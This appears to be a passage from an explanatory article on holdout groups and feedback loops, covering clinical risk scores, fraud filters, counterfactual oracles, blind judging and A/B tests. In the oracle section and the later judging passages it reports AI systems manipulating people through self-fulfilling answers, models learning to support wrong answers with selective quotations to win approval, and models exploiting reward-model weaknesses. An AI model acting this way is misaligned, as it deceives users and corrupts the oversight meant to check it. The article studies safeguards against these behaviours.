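| 100,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2% |

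A national health service can therefore hold out a much smaller share of its patients than a single hospital can. Holding out too many patients is also safer than holding out too few. With a million patients, a holdout that is 10,000 too small leads to about 100 extra complications, while one that is 10,000 too large leads to about 33.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the formula to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,300 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A more flexible estimation method gave 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases. The original patient data weren't public, so the researchers used synthetic records to estimate how accuracy improves with more data.

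They also compared holdouts with the alternatives, measuring how much more each strategy costs than a perfect score would. If risks keep drifting, this excess grows at least in proportion to N when a hospital either never updates its score or retrains it on treated patients. With well-chosen holdouts and frequent enough updates, it grows only as N^(2/3), so the excess per patient shrinks as the population grows. The proof assumes that costs rise with the score's error and that risks drift gradually, so it is less reassuring about a sudden change such as a new epidemic.

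### Whether withholding a score is ethical

The cost formula adds up harm across all patients, but held-out patients bear the harm while later patients get most of the benefit. A holdout also lacks the usual ethical justification for a randomised trial, which is that the medical profession is uncertain which treatment is better (*clinical equipoise*). Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a score known to help doesn't meet this condition, and a score that doesn't help isn't worth using.

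They reply that every option harms someone. Without updates, a score gets less accurate as the population changes, and retraining it on treated patients can make it underestimate the risk for patients scored later. Held-out patients can still have all the same treatments, and their doctors still assess them. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated score could be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Holding out whole hospitals or regions gives everyone in one place the same care, but care then differs between places.

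The strength of this reply depends on what a patient loses by going without a score. Chislett and colleagues see a case for a holdout with SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners use it as one consideration among many, and the harm from not having it is probably small and not immediate. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding its alerts could lead to deaths, and Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. Yet an inaccurate score also does the most harm in such cases, which strengthens the argument for a holdout as well as the objection to it.

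Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that some scores are too important to withhold from anyone. For those scores, k₁ in their formula is infinite, and the hospital has to use a less accurate score. Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system even where the risk is low.

### Letting some suspected fraud through

Stripe, which processes online payments, similarly never learns whether a payment its fraud filter blocked was fraudulent. If it trained new models only on the payments it allowed, the data would contain too little fraud and the models would "forget" how to detect it, as Senthil Nathan explains in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*. Fybish and Susnjak note a similar gap in lenders' records, which can end up covering only the loans they approved.

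As a remedy, Stripe lets through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat illustrates this with a million payments and a 5% chance of letting each suspicious one through.

| Filter's verdict | Payments | Outcomes observed | Fraud observed | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
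| Block | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each flagged payment that is let through counts as 20, as in inverse propensity weighting. By this estimate, 80% of the payments the filter flags are fraudulent, and it flags 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. New models train on the same weighted data. Without the sample, the only frauds in their training data would be the 10,000 that the old filter missed.

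The outcome is informative because it depends on whether the real cardholder later disputes the payment. Cardholders presumably don't know the filter's score, so their disputes are not reactions to it.

Letting fraud through costs money, and Manapat imagines a budget of $10,000 a month for it. The company learns most from payments close to the threshold, where it is least sure, so it should let more of those through and very few of the obvious frauds. But very small propensities make estimates unreliable. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever a single payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window they covered. A fraudster may also try one card ten times in a row, so the filter has to allow or block the whole session for the cases to be independent. Stripe waited 60 days before using the data, to give cardholders time to notice and dispute payments.

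### The oracle that learns when nobody reads its answer

Everyone can read a public forecast, so there is no obvious group to use as a holdout. The developer can instead withhold the forecast from everyone on randomly chosen occasions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes such a system for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy may favor answers that make themselves come true, and the system is designed to remove its incentive to manipulate people through its answers.

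In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event E, called an *erasure*, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome F and compares it with the answer o. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward whatever happens:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that rewards accurate estimates, such as −(F − o)². The oracle earns the most by giving the expected outcome in the case where nobody reads its answer:

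o = E[F | E]

The system can't increase its reward by influencing readers, because they see only the answers that earn no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a causal diagram where the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on those people read.

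A model retrained on the public results would settle at a forecast of 10.5 for the same company. That forecast would match a result it had helped produce, as the stamp guide's £20 price did. Only the oracle's prediction would show how the company would have done without a forecast.

The oracle learns only from erased answers, so it gathers training data slowly. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 100,000 questions. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave people without an answer more often.

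The oracle also works only for outcomes that an automatic system can measure and that occur even if nobody reads the answer. It can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if people still test the treatment after an erasure. It can't predict what will happen once people act on its answer, which is often what they want to know.

People must also do without an erased answer rather than put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle will predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. This rule would be hard to enforce where many people have access to similar models.

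*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so no real answer has to be erased. The oracle's answers are then only as good as that model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them, and records of answers that people did read may not be enough to check those predictions.

Some outcomes occur only if somebody follows an oracle's advice, such as the results of a research project that needs funding. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A funder could pay for the recommended project and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. But the recommendation may sway the people comparing the results if they know which project the oracle recommended.

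### Judges who decide without the model's case

*Blind judging* removes that influence by hiding the system's verdict or argument from the judge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when judges are not blind. They asked 410 people to label quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Some participants saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked alone.

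The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made people more confident in most comparisons, and people often adopted them. The majority labels moved closer to the model's, so the model scored higher when the researchers graded it against those labels. For example, suppose a model agrees with 60% of blind labels. If people who see its suggestions accept half of those they would otherwise have rejected, agreement rises to 80% without any change in the model.

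Participants failed comprehension checks at similar rates with and without suggestions, so the checks didn't reveal the problem. The themes are partly open to interpretation, so the labels from people who saw suggestions weren't necessarily worse. But those labels can't serve as an independent test of the model that made the suggestions.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's reading from the start, while others recorded a diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's reading. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took about as long as the others.

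Deciding first protected the radiologists from bad advice, but it also meant they benefited less from good advice. The AI was more accurate than they were, and those who saw its reading from the start did slightly better. The best procedure for treating a patient may therefore not be the best one for testing the AI, because a test needs judgments the AI hasn't influenced. Fogliato and colleagues used such judgments for scoring, taking the right answers from earlier readings in which 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each image independently.

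Judges who see nothing from the model may also lack information they need. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried showing raters an AI fact-checker's evidence without its conclusion. The raters were checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
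|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters search results and evidence was the only kind of help that improved their ratings when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. If every mistaken rating counts as agreement with the AI, agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 with no help and 2.2 with the evidence. Raters who saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate, did no better or worse than raters without help.

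These effects changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters' accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hardest sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. A display that works for new raters may therefore need retesting after a few months.

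Evidence can also mislead, because the AI chooses what to quote. Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, and the models learned to support wrong answers with well-chosen quotations. A fact-checker trained to win raters' agreement might do the same.

A frozen AI judge, like the fixed corrector in *TRUER*, applies the same standards throughout training, but the model being trained can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Nie and colleagues therefore keep the conversations they use for evaluation separate from those they use for training. They also evaluate new versions with a second reward model, which compares replies in pairs and doesn't guide reinforcement learning. But both reward models learned from people's preferences between replies, so they may share some errors.

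A judge who waits for an outcome, such as a customer returning a television, may not have to assess an argument at all. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them. But a later outcome can still be an effect of the system's output, as it was for the hospital's treated patients.

Blind judgments cost more than clicks, so developers will usually collect them for only a small sample. That sample can help correct the remaining click data by showing how often ordinary users approve of answers that blind judges consider wrong, but it has to be fairly large to do this well. With 100 wrong answers and an approval rate of 76%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. In the earlier example, an error of that size turned a true accuracy of 50% into an estimate of 36%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,800 wrong answers.

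### What an A/B test measures

Because an A/B test assigns users to versions at random, a difference in their reactions that is too large to be chance must come from the version. With r for the reaction the developer measures, the test estimates:

E[r | do(version B)] − E[r | do(version A)]

This formula, like a reweighted log, does not depend on whether the reaction was deserved. The earlier example of echoing users, who judge correctly 80% of the time when they judge at all, shows how much this matters.

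| Version | Answers that are right | Users who merely echo | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 70% | 86.8% |
| More persuasive | 60% | 85% | 93.4% |
| More accurate but less persuasive | 70% | 50% | 81.0% |

An A/B test would correctly show that the persuasive version raises approval by 6.6 points and the accurate one lowers it by 5.8. A developer who used approval to measure quality would release the wrong version, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users kept on the old version don't see the new one, but like everyone else in the test, they still react to an answer they have read. Blind judges could show which version's answers are better by rating a random sample from each.

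The choice of measurement can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Nie and colleagues report both how many people use Meta's AI characters and how much those people use them. The second measure excludes anyone who didn't use them at all. Suppose half of a group chats for ten minutes a day and the other half for two, an average of six. If a new version drives away everyone in the second half, the average among the remaining users rises to ten, although nobody is chatting more. Reporting the number of users as well would show the loss.

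Meta's week-long tests were also too short to reveal slow effects. Suppose a new version makes an extra 2% of users leave each month because they gradually discover its mistakes. About 0.5% would have left after a week, which a small test could easily miss, and about 21% after a year. Adding up many short tests doesn't solve this, because each one compares a new version with a recent one and ends before slow effects appear. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in engagement over the whole period wasn't entirely due to model updates. Keeping a small group on an early version throughout would have helped to separate the effect of the updates from other causes, though those users would have had an outdated product.

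### When the holdout is no longer unexposed

A comparison also loses value if the system's influence reaches the holdout. In the hospital example, doctors may learn from the alerts which patients are at risk, then use that knowledge to treat patients whose scores they can't see. If they treat 40% of the held-out patients for this reason, the complication rate in the holdout falls from 30% to 24%, and the apparent benefit of the alerts falls from 15 percentage points to 9.

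Whether this is a mistake depends on what the hospital wants to know. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that if the doctors' new habits last, they have become part of ordinary care, and an updated score should take them into account. 24% is the right figure for updating the score, but it would understate the effect of the alerts since the hospital introduced them.

Assigning whole clinics to the holdout keeps doctors from seeing both holdout and non-holdout patients, but patients at one clinic tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes at the same clinic, 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

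Once everyone has used a system, a developer can still withdraw it from some people, but comparing them with those who keep it measures the effect of losing the system. A doctor who has relied on alerts for ten years may do worse without them than one who never had them. Blind judgments, like users' first answers, can also reflect earlier exposure to the model.

A gradual launch can provide a comparison group until everyone has been exposed to the system. Chislett and colleagues describe a Welsh trial of a score for emergency admissions that used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which clinics start using a system in random order. Clinics still waiting serve as the comparison until the last one starts. Manapat advises developers to plan how they will evaluate or update a model before they deploy it, as do Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues.
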